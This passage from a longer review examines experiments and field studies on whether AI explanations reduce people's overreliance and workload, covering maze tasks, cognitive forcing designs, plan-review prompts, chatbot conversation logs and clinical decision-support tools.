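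The officer reads the explanation only in the last row, where the file is long and the bank has replaced the codes with plain words. On a short file, she skips even the plain version because she can manage without it. If a wrong decision lost her 100 minutes, she would lose an average of 10 minutes per file by accepting the answer, compared with 6.5 by checking the coded explanation on a long file, so even that explanation would be worth checking.

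In this example, the useful explanation leads the officer to spend two minutes on a long file that she would otherwise have clicked through without checking. Workload can therefore be higher with an explanation than with the AI's answer alone because people have started checking the answer.

The account is rather flexible, because whenever an explanation fails to reduce overreliance, one can say that checking it still took too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret several earlier failures this way. In a reading comprehension test, for example, reading the AI's reasons takes about as much effort as reading the passage. This interpretation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and a proper test has to set the effort of checking in advance.

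### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues studied the effort of checking an AI's answer in five online experiments with 731 people in total. People solved mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot tests. Its explanation was a line showing the suggested route, and when the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. The researchers varied the effort by changing the design of the mazes and explanations, and did not rely on workload ratings. To limit the influence of trust, they didn't tell people how accurate the AI was.

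The first experiment varied the difficulty of the task by using mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. The line made no difference to overreliance in the small mazes. In the medium ones, overreliance was slightly lower with the line, but the difference could be due to chance. In the large ones, it was clearly lower. If the published estimates are log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in a large maze were nearly six times as high without the line. Someone who would accept half of the wrong answers without the line would then accept about 15% of them with it.

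The second experiment made the explanation harder to use by replacing the line with written directions ("left, up, right"). People overrelied on the AI more with the directions than with the line, and about as much as when they saw only the AI's answer. According to Stanford HAI's article for general readers, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, checking the directions was as complex as solving the maze.

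The third experiment made mistakes more obvious, either by ending the line at the wall or by colouring it blue from there on. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it, with three wrong answers each. A system that can colour its own mistakes could also correct them instead. Both experiments compared new participants with people from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the explanations being compared. The recruitment rules were the same, so this probably matters little for the larger differences.

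In the fourth experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when getting a maze right earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. Adding the line had a larger effect than this increase in reward, according to the published estimates.

The fifth experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. They chose between solving a maze with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for the line in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. This partly answers the worry about flexibility, because it measures the value of an explanation separately from overreliance. The amounts are rough, though, because offers should keep falling as a person keeps accepting less money for an explanation, but under the published formula the offer goes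 back up after the second acceptance in a row.

### When difficulty means doubt

Two years later, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The researchers were interested in 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured the difficulty of each one by how much people disagreed about it without AI:

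Difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) / 0.8

The difficulty is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 0.5 if 60% agree, and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions.

On easy biographies, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often with highlights than without. Overreliance rose with difficulty in both groups, but it rose faster with highlights. On the hardest biographies, the highlights no longer helped and may have done harm. The evidence is moderate. The effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty for agreement with the AI (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118). The analysis accounted for differences between people but not between biographies, so a few unusual biographies could have produced the pattern. Zhang and colleagues did not measure workload.

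The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "difficult" means something different in each. A large maze takes more work, but it has one correct exit, and anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits two professions. Highlighting "patients" shows why the AI chose physician, but it doesn't rule out surgeon. An explanation reduces the effort of checking only if the reader knows what a right answer would look like. Similarly, the loan officer can establish that the bank caused the late payments, but she can't determine from a list of factors whether 45% of income is too much debt for this applicant.

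The benefit on easy biographies is still surprising, since people who can easily answer for themselves shouldn't need the highlights. Zhang and colleagues had also expected no effect there. Everyone in a trial run had solved the small mazes, but even on the easiest biographies, people chose wrong answers more often when the AI suggested them than when they had no AI, so there was some overreliance to reduce.

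### Making people think first

Designers can also leave the explanation as it is and make accepting the AI's answer take more effort. Cognitive forcing does this by adding steps that make users think first. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared plain and forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave the carbohydrate savings and flavour match as reasons. It missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. In the plain designs, people saw the suggestions and reasons immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button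 to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Task was difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| System was complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
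| Trust (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points without making the task feel harder. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy, which suggests that people followed some good advice less often. The published averages imply that people with forcing found the main source on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people with plain explanations.

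Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support only a weak version of this claim. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The stronger claim rests on correlations. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and people who found the task more difficult did better. But noticing the AI's errors would make someone trust it less, so the ratings may partly be a result of catching errors.

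The researchers also asked whether forcing helps people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it and from 50% to 37% among the others, but the second drop was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. However, significance in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, and the difference between a 20-point and a 13-point drop could easily be due to chance here. Both groups also got better at finding the main source when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others. Only those who enjoy it became significantly better at the whole task, including the replacement. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the other kind, while the other group rated both kinds about the same.

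Researchers have since tried to make people think by leaving out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants got an AI's solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect solutions. They give people less to read but more to work out, so reading time would be an especially poor measure of their workload.

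### Questions about an AI's plan

Many language-model tools now show a plan before they carry out a task, and users can accept a plan as carelessly as an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to state the AI's assumptions in at least one step. A second group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

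Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively without increasing cognitive load. Overreliance was lowest in that group and highest in the group asked the what-if question, and the difference between the two was significant (p = .008). But neither group differed significantly from the one that just clicked "Proceed", so the main results don't show that either question worked better than no question.

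An appendix ranks the four conditions in exactly the reverse order of the main results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it reports accuracy of 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if question. It also reports that people did better on the tasks with errors, but the main results show the opposite. The most likely reason for both reversals is that the analysis counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, the true figures are 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, and the case for the assumptions question may be stronger than the main results suggest. But the appendix also gives conflicting p-values for the comparison with no question (.002 and .33), so only a corrected analysis could settle this.

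Average workload, measured with the NASA-TLX without its physical demand item, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .39). With 45 to 60 people per group, that doesn't rule out a modest increase. People rated the assumptions question as significantly less demanding than the two questions together. They also rated the pair as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. The paper reports trust in AI tools only from before the tasks, when the groups were similar, so it is unclear whether the questions changed people's trust.

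### Clear or skipped

If people weigh effort against benefit, they should skip explanations that seem unlikely to tell them anything new. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found evidence of this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). They analysed responses from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. People first gave their own answer, then saw an AI's suggestion, either alone or explained by highlighted data, a bar chart or a text, and could change their mind.

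The researchers had hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people made their final decision within five seconds, enough time to read about 20 words. (That figure probably includes people who saw no explanation, since the median for all final decisions was 5.9 seconds.)

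People took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so 87% is a poor estimate of how often people skip explanations in general. Spillner and colleagues also think they hid the instruction too well. Skimming did not make people less accurate. Final answers were right 75% of the time when people took under two seconds and 67% when they took over 20, perhaps because they spent longer on cases they found hard.

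People took about four times as long when they saw a text explanation as when they saw only the AI's suggestion, but the extra time did not mean they checked the explanation well. They were also more likely to switch to the AI's answer. When people with no experience of AI saw the explanation and disagreed with the suggestion, they switched 77% of the time if the AI was right and 73% of the time if it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The researchers compared these small subgroups without a formal test, but the inexperienced people seem to have found the explanation convincing whether or not the AI was right.

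An explanation may get a low workload score because it was clear or because people skipped it. Researchers can tell which from reading time only at the extremes, such as one second on a 40-word paragraph. Clicks and eye movements show whether people looked. Researchers can check whether people took anything in by asking about something that appears only in the explanation, such as which factor counted most. They should ask such questions sparingly, because people who expect them will read more carefully.

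The most useful data come from wrong answers that the explanation exposes. If people report little effort and catch these errors more often than people who saw only the answer, the explanation was clear. If they report little effort and accept the errors, they skipped the explanation or it misled them. People overrelied less on the AI when they saw the line through the large mazes, so they could hardly have ignored it. Without workload ratings, we can't tell whether they found it easy to use.

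### Useful effort when time is short

| Study | Compared with | Workload | Accuracy | Trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | The AI's answer alone | Varied by design | Higher with the line in large mazes | Less overreliance in large mazes, no change in small ones |
| Zhang and colleagues | The AI's answer alone | Not measured | When the AI was wrong, higher on easy decisions only | Less overreliance on easy decisions only |
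| Buçinca and colleagues | A plain explanation | Difficulty 2.86 → 2.84 of 5 | 56% → 57% | Overreliance 64% → 48%; trust 3.91 → 3.72 of 5 (not significant) |
| Ghosh and colleagues | The same plan without questions | No significant difference | No significant difference in the main results | No significant difference in overreliance; trust reported only from beforehand |
| Spillner and colleagues | The AI's suggestion alone | Not rated; about 4 times as long with text | 66% before the AI's suggestion, 72% after (all versions) | Switched to the AI's answer more often with a chart or text |

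The argument for deliberately adding effort is that some effort is useful, as the idea of germane load suggests. In the meal experiment, forcing people to think reduced overreliance, and they did not rate the task as harder. One objection is that busy people will not put up with the extra effort. A 30-second wait on each of forty files would add 20 minutes to the loan officer's work. Having to decide first would take her even longer, because she would have to assess every file before getting any help.

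Time pressure may also weaken the benefit of deciding before seeing the AI's answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people in a hurry were significantly faster when they saw the AI's answer first than when they had to decide first. Overreliance rose marginally under pressure in the group that decided first, although the researchers caution that this probably depends on how rushed people were at each stage. A hurried officer might enter any answer just to see the AI's.

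Buçinca and colleagues warn that users may resist forcing designs. Their experiment couldn't test this, because participants were doing a short paid task and could not switch to a more convenient tool. In the writing-plan experiment, some people may have given up. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started out equal in size, but 60 people finished with the "Proceed" button and only 45 with the assumptions question. At least a fifth of the second group must have dropped out. The question probably wasn't the reason, since 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both it and the what-if question. Still, the 45 who stayed may have been more patient than average, which could make the results look better than they should. In separate interviews, ten of 12 people wanted at least one of the questions in their everyday tools, but they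 had only tried them for an hour.

Even patient users may not benefit from thinking first every time. In the meal experiment, forcing people to think first raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, the gains outweigh the losses only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, forcing would correct about two decisions in every hundred and spoil four or five. The 21% threshold is very rough because the 5-point loss could be due to chance. Still, a more accurate AI makes fewer errors for forcing to catch.

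It therefore makes more sense to force people to think only on selected cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest doing this where it is likely to improve the decision, taking into account how uncertain the AI is. The bank could, for example, make officers decide first whenever an applicant's score is within five points of the pass mark, which would spare them most of the delay. But the applicant whose late payments were the bank's own fault scored 48 against a pass mark of 55, so officers would not have to decide first on her file.

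## Evidence from clinics and everyday chatbot use

People who use AI for their own purposes have something at stake, get interrupted and can stop reading whenever they like. Few of the experiments described so far reproduced any of these conditions. Studies of everyday use come closer, but they mostly infer workload from users' behaviour or recollections, and they rarely separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of everything else an AI tool does.

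### Repeated requests and confused replies

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman) is the largest of these studies. It covers about 84,600 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini from July to October 2025, roughly half about money and half about health. Volunteers in the United States were paid to share their chat histories. They did not rate their workload, so the researchers looked for two signs that a user was struggling.

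The first sign was a repeated request. A program removed common words and compared each message with all the user's earlier ones in the same conversation. It took the highest of three scores: the similarity of the wording, the share of the two messages' combined words that appeared in both, and 0.85 times the share of the shorter message's words that also appeared in the longer one. A score of 0.72 or more counted as a repeat.

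This rule also counts ordinary follow-up questions as repeats. If someone asks about "fixed mortgage rates" and then about "fixed mortgage rates for first-time buyers", all three words of the first message recur in the second, so the third score is 0.85 and the program counts a repeat, even if the user understood the first answer. Requests to write something had 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of a repeat in both domains, perhaps because people who want another version of an email ask for it in similar words.

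The second sign was a message saying that the AI's answer was confusing, such as "I don't get your answer". A language model trained on labelled examples distinguished these messages from questions about the subject, such as what a term means. It did very well on test messages, but the researchers had added artificial messages to the examples, and real ones may be harder to classify.

Wang and colleagues then measured the AI's answers up to the first repeat or the first request for clarification, or across the whole conversation if neither sign appeared. They recorded the answers' length, readability, formatting, density (the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words) and variety of vocabulary. They used logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the odds of each sign changed with these features. The models adjusted for the topic, the user's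 goal, the chatbot and the user's writing style, and allowed for people who contributed many conversations.

### What came before the trouble

Neither length nor readability was consistently related to difficulty. Longer answers went with fewer repeated requests, with the odds falling 0.3% for each extra word, or about a quarter for every 100 words. In the finance conversations, length alone had no clear relationship with requests for clarification, but longer answers went with fewer such requests if they were loosely written and more if they were dense. Readability had no clear relationship with repeated requests, and answers with shorter words and sentences went with slightly more requests for clarification.

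In the most consistent result, more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when answers were short, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer. The pattern appeared in both the finance and health conversations. In the finance conversations, the advantage had vanished by about 600 words, though the researchers warn against using this figure as a general threshold. They suggest that readers have a "complexity budget" and can cope with one kind of demand as long as the others are modest. This is only an interpretation, though it resembles the idea of interacting elements in cognitive load theory.

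The results for length may have a simpler explanation. Conversations with more messages have more chances to contain a repeat, and the models don't adjust for the number of messages. If conversations with many quick messages tend to have short answers, which seems likely, short answers will be associated with more repeats even when everybody understands them.

The two signs also sometimes changed in opposite directions. Answers with more headings, lists and bold text were associated with more repeated requests in both domains, but with fewer requests for clarification in the health conversations. If both signs reflected cognitive load, they should agree more often. The researchers acknowledge that neither measures it directly.

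Some requests for clarification may be a good thing. People trying to learn about finance had about 2.6 times the odds of asking for clarification, while people looking up a simple fact had odds about a quarter lower. Learning is harder than looking something up, but someone who wants to learn has more reason to keep asking until the answer makes sense.

Users who give up silently are a bigger problem for this method. Someone who gets an 800-word answer about pensions, reads two lines and closes the app shows neither sign of difficulty. If long answers make people leave more often, those answers will look easier to read than they are.

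The design also can't show what caused the difficulty. Gemini users had about four times the odds of a repeated request, even after the adjustments, but people chose their own chatbot, and fewer than 4% of the conversations were with Gemini. The researchers did not measure whether users understood the answers, trusted them or acted on them. Most of the answers were presumably about topics like mortgages or symptoms rather than the chatbot's own reasons, so the study is better evidence about AI-written text in general than about AI explanations.

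### Kidney patients and premature births

In clinical studies, researchers can ask people about their workload directly. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called AICare with 16 doctors, nurses and trainees at three hospital sites in China. Thirteen worked in nephrology (kidney medicine) and estimated dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year. The other three worked in obstetrics and estimated the risk of premature birth.

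AICare shows a patient's predicted risk as a curve over successive visits, with a ranked list of the factors behind it. Clinicians can click on a factor to see its history. The tool also provides a written recommendation and a comparison with other patients. Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five with a static page of the same records, and the order varied.

The hospitals use AICare in their daily work, and Zhu and colleagues call this a real-world study, but the participants judged stored, anonymous cases in a quiet office with a researcher present. Their answers did not affect any patient's treatment, and no ward staff were waiting for them.

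Average workload (Raw TLX) was 47.5 with the static page and 41.6 with AICare (p = .023). The reduction was about 6 points for both junior and more senior clinicians, though the researchers describe it as particularly pronounced among the juniors. It was statistically significant only for the juniors, whose ratings changed more consistently.

| | Juniors, without → with AICare | Seniors, without → with AICare |
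|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX (0–100) | 51.5 → 45.7 | 44.4 → 38.4 |
| Time per case | 111 s → 75 s | 114 s → 132 s |
| Correct assessments | 73% → 60% | 56% → 80% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.0 → 3.7 | 3.5 → 3.7 |

Only the juniors' fall in workload and the seniors' rise in confidence were significant. The times come from the three juniors and nine seniors with usable screen recordings, and the accuracy figures come from three juniors and five seniors at one hospital. The juniors' apparent loss of accuracy is a drop from 11 correct assessments out of 15 to 9. This is not evidence of harm, but a tool that makes juniors faster and less burdened needs a much better test of whether it also makes them careless.

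Senior clinicians took 18 seconds longer per case with AICare, though this could be due to chance. They inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, against 0.6 for the juniors, and more often compared the patient's history with the current readings. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as "adversarial verification", in which experts test the AI's logic instead of accepting it. In interviews, one chief physician described using the tool for "verification and comparison". But several participants found the chart messy or overwhelming when it showed many indicators at once, so the cursor movements could also reflect attempts to read it.

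The design can't show whether the explanations reduced workload. The static page had no prediction, risk curve or interactive charts, and AICare added all three at once. The researchers mainly credit the way the tool turned tables of old test results into visible trends. A good chart of the same results, without AI, might have saved much of the work. To find out, they would have needed to test two more versions, one with only the charts and one with the charts and the prediction but no explanations.

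Participants rated their trust in AICare at 5.2 out of 7. The researchers deliberately included some cases with wrong predictions, but the paper does not report how often participants followed those predictions.

### A report before the patient arrives

In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 131 clinicians in England's National Health Service who assess new patients with anxiety or depression. Some patients refer themselves through a chatbot called Limbic Access, which questions them and sends the clinician a structured report with their symptom scores, risk level and most likely problems. Others come through their doctor or by telephone, often with only brief notes.

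Recalling the previous 30 days, the clinicians rated both kinds of assessment on five NASA-TLX items, leaving out physical demand. On a scale from 0 to 6, workload averaged 3.5 with the AI report and 3.9 without it, a difference equivalent to about 7 points out of 100.

Clinicians found assessments with the report less mentally demanding, less rushed and less unpleasant. Their ratings of how hard they had to work did not differ significantly, although the paper's discussion lists effort among the improvements. They also found it easier to prepare and to finish on time, perhaps because patients had already answered many of the questions.

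The clinicians judged real appointments, but from memory and in a single sitting. They always answered about the AI-supported assessments first, and they knew what the survey was comparing. The patients were not randomly assigned. People who refer themselves through a chatbot may be younger or have simpler problems, and the researchers had no patient data to check this. At least one author is affiliated with Limbic, which makes the tool.

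Even a randomised version of the study would not have isolated the effect of an explanation, because the report also supplies extra facts about the patient, organises them and adds the AI's conclusion. The symptom scores may help a clinician see why the AI suggests panic disorder, but they would be useful without that suggestion. Mircea and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy or reliance on the AI, so we cannot tell whether a clinician who asked fewer questions did so because the report was good or only because it was convincing.

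### When professionals want an explanation

Interviews help show why people can welcome an explanation on one occasion and find the same one a nuisance on another, though they can't measure workload. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart-care professionals three explanations of the same prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. The first was a bar chart of how much each blood value contributed, the second was a table of changes that would have lowered the risk, and the third was a rule using two values.

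Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked the bar chart first, mostly because they could read it at a glance. Seven complained that the counterfactual table took too long to read, and six initially mistook its three scenarios for readings over time. Counterfactuals had lowered cognitive load in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, so their effect on workload probably depends heavily on whether people see a single change or a grid of numbers. Some clinicians also worried that the table could suggest bad treatment, such as giving a transfusion just because a higher haemoglobin value would have lowered the predicted risk.

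The rule was the quickest to read, but ten people found it too simple to be very useful. "I already knew that", one said. "I don't need the AI to restate it." This is a clear case of expertise reversal. Others thought the rule might suit a general practitioner or a discharge letter.

Several participants wanted to see the bar chart by default and open the table with one click when a prediction didn't immediately convince them. In another interview study, *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 professionals said reasons would give them more confidence in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one. Sixteen said a tool had to be simple and work with their existing records system or people wouldn't use it. One family doctor would accept a tool only if it didn't involve "constant clicks".

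These preferences fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. They also reveal a weakness in offering explanations on request. A clinician who opens the explanation only when the AI's answer is surprising will not open it when both have made the same mistake. The loan officer who already thinks that two late payments are disqualifying has no reason to open the explanation when the tool shows "Decline", and so never learns that the bank caused the late payments.

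Radiologists seem to want AI mainly for work where they have little time to spare for explanations. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees, and nearly all were interested in using AI. The most popular uses were workflow management, routine diagnosis and flagging urgent findings, and very few chose help with rare or difficult cases. Most wanted explanations so that they could trust the model, and many wanted to check which features it had used. An explanation that takes a minute to check could cancel out the time AI saves on a routine scan.

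Other clinicians check for themselves by experimenting. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, analysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. Some clinicians felt they got too little information about AI tools, while others found it too technical. One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. Changing the input this way takes more work than reading a ready-made counterfactual, but it answers the doctor's own question.

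Explanations can also make professionals distrust a system by exposing its bad reasoning. One AICare user objected when the system's written summary named digestive disease as a risk for a patient whose record showed none. "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it", she said. The explanation was still useful because it helped her catch an error that a risk score alone would have hidden.

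Professionals' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how they use them. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) found that 88% of 33 physicians considered it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. The trust figure combines all the explanation formats tested, so it can't show whether the explanations made the false diagnoses more convincing.

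### What real work adds and what it hides

| Study | Compared with | Cases | Workload | Accuracy | Trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* | Answers with other lengths, wording and formatting | Users' own questions | Not rated; two signs of difficulty | Not measured | Not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same records on a static page without AI | Stored | TLX 47.5 → 41.6 | 63% → 73% (not significant) | Trust 5.2 of 7, rated for AICare only |
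| Mircea and colleagues | Ordinary referrals | Live, recalled later | 3.9 → 3.5 (scale 0–6) | Not measured | Not measured |

Laboratory researchers can decide what appears on the screen (in the breast ultrasound experiment, one new kind of information at a time), make sure the AI is sometimes wrong, and record what people look at. According to the survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), some researchers also log clicks on explanations and the time people spend on them. None of the three studies in the table can show which explanations people read in their everyday work.

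Medical researchers have a practical reason for relying on stored cases. Haas and colleagues point out that an AI system generally has to be certified as a medical device before anyone can evaluate it in live care, and that developers must demonstrate its transparency to get it certified. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) describe one compromise in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, an 18-month study of a team in Norway building an AI to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The hospital allowed a test with nine real patients, but clinicians could see the prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

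Standard methods of explaining the model did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction, which they could examine and compare with their own assessment, helped them come to trust the model. Only three clinicians took part, and the researchers did not measure workload. The study's design protected the infants, but it also excluded the situation where workload matters most, when a clinician is short of time and the AI's answer could still change the decision.

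Stakes and interruptions could change the results in either direction. A doctor responsible for a real patient has more reason to check an explanation than someone paid to classify pictures, but also has phone calls to answer and other patients waiting. Hertzum found higher TLX scores in real clinical work, which suggests that clinicians have less capacity to spare for reading, but the scores don't measure whether they respond by reading faster, skipping explanations or working late.

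Repeated use is even harder to imitate. A bar chart that confuses a clinician on the first morning may take two seconds to read by the hundredth patient, or the clinician may have stopped looking at it. Opinions can also change within a single session. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from scans, and explanations did not slow them significantly (17.2 seconds without, 19.6 with). But their comfort with using such a tool at work fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 by the end of the study. It is unclear whether the explanations caused this drop, because the clinicians also saw how the AI performed during the session.

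People who use an AI tool for years don't necessarily settle on the same habits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how often radiologists disagreed with an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Those most inclined to disagree changed the most, but large differences between radiologists remained after five years. The study is not about explanations, but it suggests that an average from a one-hour experiment may describe few of a tool's long-term users.

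A hospital could combine some of the advantages of both settings by recording when clinicians open an explanation and occasionally asking them to rate their effort on a single question. Measuring overreliance would be harder. Researchers can't ethically put wrong advice in a real patient's file, so they would have to wait for the AI to make mistakes and then confirm them, which could take a year for AICare's dialysis patients.
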